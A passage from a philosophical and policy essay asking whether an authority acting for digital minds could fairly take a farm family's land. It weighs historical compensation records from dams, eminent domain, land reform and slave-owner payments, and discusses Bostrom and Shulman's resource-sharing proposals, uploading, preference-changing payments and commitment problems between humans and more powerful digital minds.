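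The objections to relying on odds are weaker when there is a 1% chance that everyone will be ruined, although compensation is harder to provide. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their argument does not apply when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, because no one ends up worse off than anyone else. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable only if someone will almost certainly suffer it, and in this case there is a 99% chance that nobody will. Even an ex post contractualist might therefore discount the loss. Yet many people would think a 1% chance of ruining everyone is worse than certainly ruining 1% of people, and contractualists who assess each person's complaint separately have trouble explaining why.

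But if the digital minds prospered in the outcome that ruined humanity, losses would no longer be perfectly correlated across everyone who matters morally. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's concern for the worst-off would apply again. The minds could pay compensation, but humans would then depend on the beings that had gained from their loss.

An irreversible loss also weakens the idea that gains and losses even out over time. When a scheme ruins one person in 100, that person can sometimes recover in the next round. If a 1% risk of permanent, shared ruin recurs 100 times, the chance that it happens at least once is about 63%, and no later round can repair it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) raise the related worry that if expropriations and revolutions kept happening at their historical rate but on digital timescales, one human lifetime would contain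 a very large number of them. They conclude that human security requires extremely stable protections.

Consent is hard to obtain for a permanent change that affects everyone. A majority can vote for it, but people who voted no have not consented, and people not yet born cannot consent. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. A lease that lapsed unless humans renewed it would let later generations give or refuse consent.

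### Asking people who are easy to persuade

Actual consent is the best answer to most of these objections, but it may be least reliable when powerful AI systems are asking for it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that such systems, or people using them, might easily persuade humans. Suppose 95% of people would accept a scheme after a year of conversation with an AI adviser, whether it was good or bad for them. Their agreement would be no evidence that the scheme was good for them. It would also be doubtful whether their agreement counted as permission if the adviser had misled them or exploited their weaknesses.

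Bostrom and Shulman propose stronger standards for informed consent, special interfaces or guardian AIs to protect people, and restrictions, at least at first, on extremely persuasive systems. They also warn that informed consent may not protect AIs engineered to agree. Humans would face the same problem if the authority shaped their wishes before asking for permission. A guardian AI would help only if people could verify that it was not working for the authority.

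People could try to reach an agreement before either side has that much power. Bostrom and Shulman return to the division that would leave humans 0.01% of all resources and give super-beneficiaries the rest. They suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, the 0.01% could be at least 90% as desirable as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. An even chance of getting everything or nothing would be only 50% as desirable to humans as having everything. A utilitarian acting for the super-beneficiaries would also value that gamble at about 50% of the best outcome, but would value the division at about 99.99%.

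Both sides therefore have a reason to agree while the outcome is uncertain, and if they did, the agreement would be real. Digital minds that do not yet exist could not sign it, so their future makers would have to commit themselves on the minds' behalf. The agreement would bind only the people who accepted it, so if the farm family refused to join, the authority could not treat other humans' signatures as the family's consent.

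## What happened when people were compensated for land and homes

A family that refuses every agreement has to rely on whatever the taker pays. Governments have taken land and homes from many millions of people and promised most of them something in return. The governments' record is evidence about two premises of the argument for taking the farm: that the payment leaves the owners no worse off (premise 3) and that the taker will pay (premise 4).

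### Dams

In 2000, the independent World Commission on Dams estimated that dams had physically displaced 40 to 80 million people. WRM's *The World Commission on Dams report* quotes the commission's conclusion that planners frequently failed to assess or account for the social harm. In his 2005 book *The Future of Large Dams*, the anthropologist Thayer Scudder compared resettlement at 50 dams, 44 of which had enough information for him to judge the outcome. He judged that most displaced people became poorer at 36 of them, regained their old standard of living at five and improved on it at three. Scudder began his career by studying 57,000 Tonga people whom the Kariba Dam displaced in what are now Zambia and Zimbabwe. For most of his career he hoped that a well-run dam could do more good than harm, but he had given up that hope by the age of 84, according to International Rivers' *Large Dams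 Just Aren’t Worth the Cost*.

The sociologist Michael Cernea, who worked on the World Bank's resettlement policy, tried to explain why displaced people so often become poor. His *Eight Main Risks* (1996) lists the ways this happens. People may lose their land, jobs and homes, and become marginal in the local economy. They may also go hungry, fall ill or die sooner, and lose both the use of common forests and pastures and the community that used to help them. Compensation usually covers only the land and buildings on an official's list.

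Cernea argues that cash alone is not enough, because at best it returns what people had, and in practice it usually returns less. Suppose 1,000 families each receive 100 for a field worth 100, and all look for new fields nearby. If their demand raises the price to 125, and each purchase costs another 5 in fees and travel, a family can afford only about three-quarters of a field. Officials also undercount assets, pay late or keep some of the money. Cernea wants projects to invest in new livelihoods for the people they displace, funded partly from project profits. His evidence shows that cash has often failed, but many of the same projects also paid too little, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from paying in cash.

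The Sardar Sarovar Dam in western India is a better test, because many of the families it displaced received farmland. In 2017, about three decades after resettlement, researchers surveyed random samples of displaced families and of former neighbors who had lived high enough above the reservoir to stay. Altitude largely determined who had to move, so the comparison is fairer than most. The displaced families were far more likely to own televisions, cellphones and vehicles, and they had better access to schools, hospitals and markets for their crops. But some of the benefit may have come from living closer to towns rather than from the land. Owning more also doesn't establish premise 3, since a family can be richer and still wish it had been able to stay.

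The World Bank's current resettlement standard, ESS5, has applied to new investment projects since October 2018. Borrowers must avoid displacing people where they can. When they can't, they must pay replacement cost, which includes the property's market value and the expense of acquiring a substitute, and help people restore their livelihoods to at least their earlier level. They must offer replacement land, where feasible, to people who live off the land, and must generally compensate people before taking possession. People with no legal title to their land receive help with resettlement and payment for their buildings and crops, but not for the land itself.

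It is unclear how much improving the rules helps. IIED's *Resettlement from large dams* reports that international lenders have kept improving their policies, but that no research in scientific journals confirms that displaced people now fare better. World Bank evaluators thought a government's own commitment mattered most. They gave the example of Yantan in China, where resettlement succeeded because officials had a clear mandate to restore incomes. Yet by China's own estimates, only about a third of the more than 20 million people displaced by its water projects had resettled well.

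### Eminent domain in American cities

In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that a Connecticut city could take homes for a private redevelopment intended to bring jobs and tax revenue. Susette Kelo, who had refused to sell her house, eventually settled for about $442,000. An appraiser had valued the house at $123,000 in 2000, although house prices had risen since. The redevelopment never happened, and the site stood largely empty for more than a decade.

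The decision was very unpopular. According to CHPC (2006), a New York housing policy group, 42 of the 46 state legislatures that had met since the ruling had considered eminent domain bills by the following summer, and 31 had approved measures. Some prohibited takings for economic development, and others defined "public use" more narrowly. A few states considered requiring payments above market value.

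Kelo's settlement was unusual because American law normally requires the government to pay only market value. In *Just Undercompensation*, Lee (2013) describes a consensus among scholars that this standard systematically underpays owners. Many owners receive even less than market value.

Munch (1976), in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, studied three Chicago urban renewal projects from between 1962 and 1970. She estimated each property's market value from sales in similar neighborhoods and compared it with what the city paid. As a rough approximation, the owner of a $7,000 property received about $5,000, the owner of a $13,000 property broke even, and the owner of a $40,000 property might receive two or three times its value.

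Munch attributes this pattern to the cost of going to court. Suppose a lawyer costs at least $1,000 and can raise an award by 10% of the property's value. The owner of a $40,000 property would gain at most $3,000 by hiring one, while the owner of a $7,000 property would lose at least $300. The city could spread its legal costs over many similar parcels. If Munch is right, a legal right to market value is worth most to people who can afford to enforce it.

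Compensation in New York was more erratic. In *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements*, Chang (2010) used about 80,000 sales to estimate the market value of 430 properties whose owners settled with the city between 1990 and 2002. More than half of the owners received less than market value, about 40% received more, and under 10% received roughly market value. Some received less than half of market value, and others more than one and a half times as much as their property was worth. Chang blames inaccurate and easily biased appraisals. He found no factor that predicted which owners were paid well, so his results do not confirm Munch's pattern.

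Chang (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Court‐Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City*, found that when owners went to court, judges usually sided with the taker. He could value only 27 of the properties, and in every case the owner had claimed more than Chang's estimate. He and Munch both had to estimate market value statistically, so some of the apparent overpayments and underpayments may be errors in their estimates.

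Payment can also come late. The New York Sun's *Owners Ousted From Times Site Awaiting Payout* describes owners and tenants who were still pursuing claims about three and a half years after losing their premises. The state paid 9% annual interest on any difference between its offer and the final award. On a shortfall of $100,000, that comes to $31,500 over three and a half years. This may be fair payment for the delay, but it doesn't help a shopkeeper who needs the money now to open somewhere else.

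### Who refused at Singur

In 2006 the Indian state of West Bengal took 997 acres at Singur for a Tata factory that would build a very cheap car. The villagers learned of the plan from newspapers, according to a 2014 presentation by Ghatak, Mitra and colleagues. Their main study of the case, *Land Acquisition and Compensation in Singur* (2012), surveyed 1,101 households in 12 villages. The sample included 1,127 plots that the state had taken, and the owners had refused compensation for about 60% of them.

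The state promised market value plus 30%. The rate was higher for *sona* land, which is irrigated and bears several crops a year, than for *sali* land, which bears one. The table compares the promised rates, in rupees per acre, with what owners of higher-lying fields reported.

| Type of land | Market value, according to owners | Official rate plus 30% | Offer that owners reported |
|---|---|---|---|
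| *Sona* | 900,000 | 1,144,000 | 880,000 |
| *Sali* | 860,000 | 782,000 | 880,000 |

Owners of *sona* land should have received well over market value but reported offers slightly below it on average. This was probably because officials relied on land records dating back to British rule, and farmers had since improved many of their fields without getting the records changed. Owners described 37% of the acquired area as *sona*, but the records listed only 4% as *sona*. Individual offers were often further from market value than the averages suggest, because market values varied with a field's crops and location while the offers hardly varied.

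Underpayment made owners slightly more likely to refuse. An extra shortfall of 100,000 rupees an acre reduced the chance of acceptance by about three percentage points. Households that depended more on farming were also more likely to refuse, as one would expect of people attached to their land or skilled in working it. But absentee landlords who left the farming to tenants were more likely to refuse too, and people who had bought their land refused more often than those who had inherited it. Ghatak and colleagues conclude that many owners valued land as a secure investment.

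Between 2005 and 2010, the incomes of farmers who lost land they owned grew about 33% less than those of similar farmers who did not. For tenants the gap was 16%, though this estimate is less certain. Tenants were legally entitled to more than half of the crop, but the state offered them only a quarter of the compensation and had no plan to compensate farm laborers. These figures do not measure how well compensation worked for people who accepted it, because they also include owners who lost their land and refused the money.

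The survey also asked people to choose among three alternatives to cash. About 51% preferred a monthly pension, 28% a shop and 21% other land nearby. Some farmers had told the researchers they feared a lump sum would be lost to everyday spending or requests from relatives.

Protests drove Tata out of Singur in 2008, and in 2016 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to return the land. Pandey's *सिंगुर ने ठुकराया, साणंद ने अपनाया* (2026) reports that returning the land did not restore prosperity. Hindustan Times' *Bengal govt reaches out to Tata Group* (2026) describes a dispute over 7.66 billion rupees in compensation that the previous state government had not paid Tata. Business Standard's *West Bengal govt in talks with farmers to acquire 997 acres* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the state was again negotiating with Singur's farmers for 997 acres, after a minister announced a truck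 factory.

### Land reform in Taiwan, Zimbabwe and South Africa

Land reforms take property from large owners and give it to people who have little or none. In 1953 Taiwan's government made landlords sell most of the farmland they rented out, and resold it to the tenants. It set the price at two and a half times the annual yield of the land's main crop. Landlords received 70% of this in bonds payable in rice or sweet potatoes over ten years, and 30% in shares of four state-owned companies.

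The price was well below full compensation for a landlord who would otherwise have kept collecting rent. Suppose a field produced 100 sacks of rice a year, of which the law already limited rent to 37.5. The price was 250 sacks, with 175 paid as bonds and the rest as shares. At 4% interest, the bonds would pay the landlord about 21.6 sacks a year in equal installments for ten years, and nothing afterward. Unless the shares did well, his income immediately fell by more than 40%. Many small landlords soon sold their shares cheaply, while a few families who kept large stakes became rich.

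Even so, the government kept its promise. Payment in crops protected landlords from inflation, and the tenants' installments over the same ten years covered the cost of the bonds. Premise 4 was therefore true in Taiwan, although premise 3 was false for many landlords.

Zimbabwe did much worse on premise 4. From 2000 its government seized most of the country's white-owned commercial farms, many of them on land that colonial governments had taken from Africans. It accepted responsibility only for improvements such as buildings and irrigation, and said Britain should pay for the land. In 2020 it agreed to pay the former owners $3.5 billion for the improvements, but it did not have the money and missed its deadlines. In April 2025 it paid the owners of 378 farms about $3.1 million, 1% of their agreed compensation, and offered them government bonds for the rest. The owners could not be sure the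 bonds would be repaid, because Zimbabwe was already behind on its foreign debts.

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed a new Expropriation Act in January 2025. It requires "just and equitable" compensation, which depends on market value and other factors, including how the owner acquired the property and how much the state has invested in it. The state may pay nothing where that would be just and equitable, which could include cases of abandoned land or land held purely for speculation. The Democratic Alliance, a party in the governing coalition, challenged the Act in court in 2025. Supporters of the Act can point out that a rule of full market value would make the state pay today's prices to buy back land that earlier governments had given to white owners for little or nothing.

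### Paying slave owners

In 1833 Parliament passed a law abolishing slavery in most of the British Empire and set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved received nothing. Most also had to keep working for their former owners without pay for much of each week, under a system called apprenticeship that lasted until 1838.

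The £20 million came to about £25 for each enslaved person, less than half their market value, so many owners did not receive full compensation by Nozick's definition. This does not mean that Parliament owed them more, because the definition applies whether or not the holder was entitled to what they lost. Nobody is entitled to own another person, so Parliament did not infringe any claim the owners had.

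If the owners had enough influence in Parliament to delay abolition, paying them may have freed people sooner. That would justify the payment as a way to get the law passed, not as something the owners deserved, and it would not have ruled out compensating the people who had been enslaved. Compensation let the owners keep much of the wealth that slavery had created and invest it in new businesses and estates, while most freed people started with no land or savings.

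If people came to own digital minds with interests like ours, and a later law freed them, following the British precedent would mean paying the human owners and giving the minds nothing. If people made fortunes by forcing such minds to work, fully compensating them for losing those fortunes would let them keep the gains from that wrong. The farm family is in a different position because owning a farm with a good power supply does not wrong the minds in storage. A very unequal distribution does not by itself show that the people who benefit from it acted unjustly.

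The same reasoning can protect humans. Suppose digital minds, or the companies behind them, gained control of most of the world's energy by fraud, and human governments later tried to recover it. If every holder were entitled to full compensation, humans would have to buy back what was rightfully theirs. Neither side can safely accept a rule that compensates current holders unless there is a way to challenge how they got the property.

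### What the better outcomes had in common

People seem to have done better when they received a way to earn a living, and not just money. Replacement land is the most familiar example, and the families from Sardar Sarovar are the best evidence that it helps. But most households surveyed at Singur preferred a pension or a shop, so it is probably better to let owners choose than to assume that farmers always want another farm. A share in the project can also protect owners if the project turns out to be worth more than anyone admitted, but as Taiwan's small landlords found, it is a poor substitute for cash if they need to sell it early.

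Bargaining power also helped owners get more. Kelo had national attention, and Chicago's richer owners could credibly threaten to go to court. In 2002, farmers near Mexico City resisted a planned airport on their land, and after a four-day standoff in which they took officials hostage, the government raised its offer about sevenfold. The farmers still refused, and the government canceled the airport. Because the offer rose so much in a few days, the first one was probably not a serious estimate of what the farmers would lose.

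Owners lose much of this power once they have moved out, which is a good reason to insist on payment first. Zimbabwe's farmers waited a quarter of a century for a tiny first installment. If a government has to pay before it takes possession, any delay in payment also delays its use of the property. Paying first does not guarantee that the amount is right, but it lets owners check premise 4 before they leave.

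These lessons are tentative, because nobody has assigned different kinds of payment to displaced people at random. Governments that provide good land may also build better roads and schools, and they may do both because protesters forced them to. The families that the Sardar Sarovar dam displaced may not be typical of people who received land elsewhere, because the project faced years of protests and lawsuits.

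The published record may also be biased in either direction. Researchers are more likely to visit a dam that caused a scandal, which would make resettlement look worse than it is. A meta-analysis of journal articles, such as *The Impacts on Livelihoods and Social Capital from Dam-Induced Resettlement* (Minardi, 2019), cannot fully correct for this. On the other hand, the families who fared worst may have died or moved to distant cities before anyone surveyed them, so surveys may understate the harm. Information about how people lived before they moved is also often poor, which makes it hard to know whether they are worse off.

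The authority that wants the farm could still act on the better-supported findings. It could pay for the family's own appraiser and lawyer, so that they could afford to contest the offer. It could inspect the farm instead of relying on old records, and let the family choose between cash, an income and another farm. It should also compensate any tenants and employees who depend on the land, and complete the payment before anyone has to leave.

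## Abundance, enhancement and uploading as payment

Governments have paid displaced owners in cash, bonds, shares and replacement land. An economy run largely by digital minds might also offer a small share of enormous wealth, a longer and healthier life, or a new existence as software. If any of these left the farm family at least as well off by their own ranking, premise 3 would be true even though every ordinary payment had failed.

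### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies.

- *Policy A:* humans receive all resources.
- *Policy B:* super-beneficiaries receive all resources.
- *Policy C:* super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% and humans receive 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom think policy C, the compromise mentioned earlier, would be about 99.99% as good as B for a utilitarian and perhaps at least 90% as good as A for humans. They also recommend it as a hedge against having the wrong moral theory and as a reasonable settlement between people who hold different theories.

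In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for humanity's share of a good outcome. They think the case for each is plausible, but weaker than the case for the one before.

- Everybody gets at least a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" development.
- Everybody gets at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
- Existing humanity controls a significant fraction of all resources and wealth, such as 10%, with a broad distribution.

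For 8 billion people, the second minimum is 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of humanity's share under policy C. The third is a tenth of the total, 1,000 times humanity's share under policy C, and a utilitarian would regard giving that up as a serious loss. The first minimum specifies a quality of life rather than an amount. That may protect people better than a fraction would, since the value of a fraction depends on how much there is to divide.

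### What a 0.01% share would be worth

Suppose humans now hold one unit of resources, and the total later grows to *R* units. Under policy C, humans would hold *R*/10,000, which is less than they have today unless the total grows at least 10,000-fold.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), humans produce energy equivalent to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the digital economy captured all of that sunlight, a 0.01% share would give humans roughly the energy they already use. Solar power from less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times today's energy use, but the same share of that would give humans only 1% of what they use now. Policy C therefore makes sense only for a civilization that has expanded into space, and humans would need a much larger share until then.

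The claim that humans would get 90% of what they want depends on how quickly extra resources stop helping them. One common assumption is that benefit grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase is worth as much as the last. Measured from today's level, policy C then gives humans this fraction of the gain they would get from having everything:

log(*R*/10,000) / log(*R*) = 1 − 4/log₁₀(*R*).

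| Total resources, compared with today's | Humans' resources under policy C | Fraction of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ times | the same as today | 0% |
| 10⁸ times | 10⁴ times | 50% |
| 10¹⁵ times | 10¹¹ times | 73% |
| 10³⁴ times | 10³⁰ times | 88% |
| 10⁴⁰ times | 10³⁶ times | 90% |

The fourth row is roughly the energy output of all reachable stars. The Sun emits about 10¹³ times the energy humans use, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 10 billion, with around 100 billion stars in each. On the logarithmic assumption, policy C would fall just short of 90% even if civilization used almost all of that energy. Measuring gains from a hundredth of today's resources would raise the 73% in the third row only to 76%.

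Policy C would deliver 90% of the possible gain much sooner if benefit levels off as resources grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume the benefit of additional resources declines faster than the logarithm implies, with a value of 1.4 on a scale where the logarithm is 1. The benefit of having *x* times today's resources is then proportional to 1 − *x*^(−0.4), which can never exceed 1. Policy C would reach 90% once total resources were about 3 million times today's and humans had 300 times what they have now. But values like 1.4 are meant for ordinary differences in income, so they are weak evidence about anyone that rich.

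Benefit might also never level off. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that someone could coherently value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more galaxies as collector's items. Policy C gives such a person only about 0.01% of the possible gain. Forethought also estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, yet give only about $50 billion to philanthropy. This is weak evidence that very rich people still find other uses for their money.

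*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reached the 90% figure. It adds that Bostrom, in his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, thought future humans might discover expensive new ways to live extremely well. He was tentative in both papers, so he did not contradict himself, but the 90% figure is better read as a guess about human desires than as a consequence of economic growth.

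Premise 3 doesn't depend on the guess, because it compares the owners' position with what they would have had if they had kept their holdings, not with owning the universe. At 10¹⁵ times today's resources, policy C would leave humans with 100 billion times what they have now. That would more than compensate anyone who cared only about the quantity of resources, whichever curve is correct. The 90% figure matters more for whether humans have reason to settle for policy C or hold out for a larger share.

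### Dividends for everyone

Recent proposals for sharing AI wealth are far more modest. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to a later Fortune article (2026). Gizmodo reports that the bill would pay Americans $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, this would cost $340 billion a year, less than 3% of the nearly $12 trillion US workers earned in 2024, according to Prospect.

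OpenAI has also suggested a public wealth fund. In a passage Futurism quotes, it says returns could go directly to citizens but names no sum. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI also wants governments to treat access to AI, like literacy, as a basic requirement for taking part in the economy. Stanford's *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* objects that such plans leave the shares with the government and never explain how a citizen would get a stake. Epoch AI describes an alternative, universal basic capital, in which people own the assets themselves and live off the dividends, though the government may restrict their right to sell. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* criticizes the Sanders plan for stopping at the national border and proposes a worldwide dividend.

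None of these payments would compensate the farm family for a taking. A neighbor who kept her farm would receive the same dividend, so the family would still be worse off by the full value of their farm. The payments are also much too small. If each person received $1,000 a year, a family of five would receive $5,000 a year, worth about $100,000 at 5% interest, or 1% of the $10 million they need.

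The answer could change if a single program took many holdings and the resulting wealth paid for everyone's dividend. The family's dividend would then depend on the takings, so it would count toward their compensation. The authority would have to show that the wealth would not have arrived anyway.

### What abundance cannot supply

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom explains that no amount of economic growth can satisfy two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. Such a yacht is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on how it compares with what other people have. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* cites the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued in 1977 that positional goods make up a growing part of what people want as they become richer. If Hirsch was right, larger payments would make people's loss of rank matter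 more, even as they covered their other losses.

An equal dividend can't restore the rank of an owner who has lost the finest farm in the county, because it raises her neighbors' incomes as much as her own. A special payment could, but only by lowering someone else's rank. Under policy C, no payment could compensate humans for lost standing relative to digital minds, if they care about it, since the minds would always hold 9,999 times as much. Premise 3 uses the owners' own ranking, so it counts any loss of rank the taking causes, even though we don't usually think people are owed anything merely because others have overtaken them.

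Land will also stay scarce. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a single lineage of AI systems that copied itself exponentially would eventually fill all available space. Even beings with no interest in reproducing would then have to compete for resources, especially if they stayed near the crowded place where the expansion began. He does not assume that this competition would be hostile, but even peaceful competition would put pressure on the places humans care about most.

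One response is to divide the universe by location. Forethought imagines one group turning the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards while a utilitarian group takes all the other reachable galaxies. The Milky Way is about one ten-billionth of the total, far less than the 0.01% in policy C. By the logarithmic measure, that share would still give humans about 71% of the possible gain, and it would include Earth. The split works because only one side cares where its resources are. It does not help the farm family while the authority needs their particular site. But if the authority expects to have plenty of power in space later, it has a reason to lease the farm now and give it back.

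Political control is also partly positional, because one group's share of the votes can rise only if another's falls. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds became a large majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them control over transfer payments and the property system itself. They suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share one vote with all the copies. Such a rule could protect human influence in a way that a larger dividend could not.

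### Being needed

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a "post-instrumental" world, in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work, which people could replace with hobbies, friendship and the arts. Deep redundancy would extend to those activities too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny machines could condition their body overnight, or to study if a machine could write knowledge into their brain.

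Bostrom is optimistic even about deep redundancy. He thinks people could enjoy intense pleasure and beauty, and could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball using only a club. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh a loss of meaning against these richer experiences, so we can't tell whether they would make up for the loss. Premise 3 doesn't need a general answer because it leaves the weighing to the owners. Two families given the same pleasures could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the pleasures had compensated them.

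In his review of *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander finds some of Bostrom's remedies contrived, such as one person promising to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to help. A more natural suggestion from the book is to honor the dead. If a grandmother hoped her descendants would remember her, no machine could do it for them. But for the farm family, honoring the dead might involve tending their relatives' graves and the fields their grandparents cleared. Taking the farm would then remove one of the few purposes that abundance leaves intact.

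The authority may not be responsible for every loss of this kind. If machines make human farmers unnecessary everywhere, the family will no longer be needed whether or not they keep their land. Full compensation covers only the losses that the taking causes, such as the loss of an orchard or animals that still depend on the family's care.

### Enhancement

Bostrom and Shulman list perfect health, extreme longevity, greater happiness and improved mental abilities among the benefits that advanced AI could bring to humans. A farmer with arthritis might gladly trade her land for a cure and another century of life. In Goodin's terms, this would mostly be ends-displacing compensation, because it would give her a different, better life without restoring her life on the farm.

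The cure also counts as payment only if the family would not have received it anyway. Suppose the authority gives it to everyone else at almost no cost, but makes the family surrender their farm for it. The cure is then no better as compensation than the universal dividend, and withholding it would pressure the family to agree.

Some enhancements lose their value when everyone has them. Alexander doubts that sport would survive if scientists could predict every athlete's performance from their genes and training, or if the richest competitor could buy the best robot body. He prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without utopian technology, where a climber who fell could die. A zone where people ate only what they grew might suit farmers better than any enhancement. But it would need land, so the authority would again be offering the family another farm.

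Enhancement also differs from cash because an owner cannot always ignore it. The family could leave $10 million untouched in a bank account, but a forced operation would infringe their claims over their own bodies as well as their claim to the land. Shulman and Bostrom add that radical changes to a human mind could destroy the person's identity. Enhancement can therefore compensate only people who agree to it, and larger changes make it less certain that the original person benefits.

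### Uploading and survival

Uploading would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy of their mind on a computer. Nobody can do this yet. Bostrom and Shulman believe that a sufficiently accurate copy would be conscious, and that the person would survive as the copy, much as a patient survives a coma. An uploaded owner could live very cheaply, think much faster and perhaps explore a perfect virtual replica of the farm, but these benefits would compensate the original owner only if she survives as the copy.

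PhilPeople's *Survey questions* list three main views of personal identity, which have different implications for an upload that destroys the original brain.

| View | What has to continue | What happens to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same living organism | She dies, and someone else enjoys the payment |
| Psychological | Memories, character and intentions, connected in the right way | She may survive |
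| Further-fact | Something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul | Nobody can tell by examining the upload |

If the biological view is right, uploading an owner against her will kills her. Giving wealth to her upload would not compensate her, just as the surgeon's $50 million for the young man's family did nothing for him. If the further-fact view is right, she might survive, but the authority would be risking her life and could never learn whether she had.

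The psychological view is the most favorable to the authority, but it has trouble with copying. If the authority made two uploads, both would remember owning the farm, and one person cannot be identical to two. Nozick later proposed that a person survives as whatever continues them closely enough and more closely than any rival. On his account, an owner whose brain survived the scan would remain herself and the upload would be someone else, so she would receive nothing if the virtual orchard went to the upload. Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival, and that psychological continuity can give us what does, even when there are two copies. An owner who agreed with Parfit might accept an upload as payment even if Nozick's account would not count it as her.

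In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like the text of a novel, which can exist in many copies. The leading theories of identity, however, treat a mind as one particular thing, like one printed copy of the novel. If he is right, even someone who holds a standard psychological view cannot assume that uploading preserves them.

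Philosophers disagree about whether someone would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt their body from new matter. According to *Who Are You?*, a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers found that 36.1% accepted or leaned toward survival, 31.1% accepted or leaned toward death, and the rest gave other answers. Survival seems at least as doubtful with uploading, which does not rebuild the body at all.

The upload's testimony would not settle whether the owner had survived, because it would remember her childhood and sincerely report that it had survived either way. An owner who understands this may still accept the risk of dying for the sake of a much longer life, but an authority has no comparable reason to impose that risk on someone who refuses. Even if uploading preserves her, premise 3 requires that she rank life as an upload at least as high as life on the farm.

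### Payments that change what people want

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character named Peer lives in a virtual world that he controls completely. As The Economist recounts, he escapes boredom by giving himself new passions, and at one point prefers to think about table legs. An authority with similar technology could make the family stop wanting their farm. They might then be delighted with the exchange, but their delight wouldn't show that the exchange had compensated them.

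Suppose the family originally scores keeping the farm at 10 and losing it while undergoing the change at 4. After the change, they score keeping the farm at 2 and life without it at 9. They would report being very satisfied in a survey after the taking, but they are worse off by the ranking they had when the authority infringed their claim. The two sets of scores may not share a scale, so the rise from 4 to 9 for life without the farm would not show that they had gained.

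Passing the satisfaction test doesn't show that a taking was fair, because an authority could make any taking pass without giving the owners anything. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If the authority could replace the family's preferences with that wish, it could take their farm, savings and freedom and leave them perfectly satisfied.

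People can still have good reasons to change their preferences. Someone who takes a course to enjoy music more, or seeks treatment for an addiction, has a reason to want the change before it happens and may be right to welcome the result. The family could likewise choose to weaken their attachment to the farm because they expected grief to spoil their lives. That choice might make the loss easier to bear, but it would not show that they had been willing to lose the farm.

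Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may misjudge such changes beforehand and then be unwilling to reverse them, because their new motives lead them to keep the changes. For digital minds, they suggest letting a saved earlier version of the mind observe the effects and approve or veto the change. Biological humans have no saved version, so the authority could instead offer the family a temporary change that ends automatically, and let them decide about a permanent one after their old preferences have returned.

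The same problem arises with the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing new digital minds to support human property and privileges, and ask whether engineering their consent would be objectionable. A new mind has no earlier preferences for its makers to override, so the design does not wrong it in the way altering the family would wrong them. But its contentment would still be a product of the design, so if humans gave such minds almost nothing, the minds' happiness with the division would not prove it fair.

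## Whether a far stronger party's promise to pay can be trusted

The taker would have to pay a dividend or a 0.01% share year after year. At present, the farm family could sue an authority that failed to pay. If digital minds, or the people who controlled them, came to run the courts, the police and the power grid, it would be up to them whether premise 4, that the taker will actually pay, held true.

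### Why sincere promises can fail

A party has a commitment problem when it would gain by making a binding promise but nothing can bind it. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) used this idea in *Rationalist explanations for war* to explain why rational states fight. War is costly, so both sides would normally prefer some settlement to fighting. But a side that expects to grow stronger may be unable to commit to honoring that settlement later.

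His model also fits humans and digital minds. Suppose the two sides divide resources worth 1 each year and value next year at 0.9 of this year, so that owning everything forever is worth 10. If humans have an 80% chance of winning a conflict now and fighting costs them 0.5, fighting now is worth 7.5 to them. A permanent 78% share would be worth 7.8, and the digital minds would also prefer keeping 22% to fighting. But from next year, humans would have only a 10% chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth 0.5 to them, the same as a permanent 5% share, so the digital minds could reduce their share to 5%. Even if humans received everything this year, waiting would be worth only 1.45 to them. They would therefore do better to fight now, although both sides would prefer the 78% deal.

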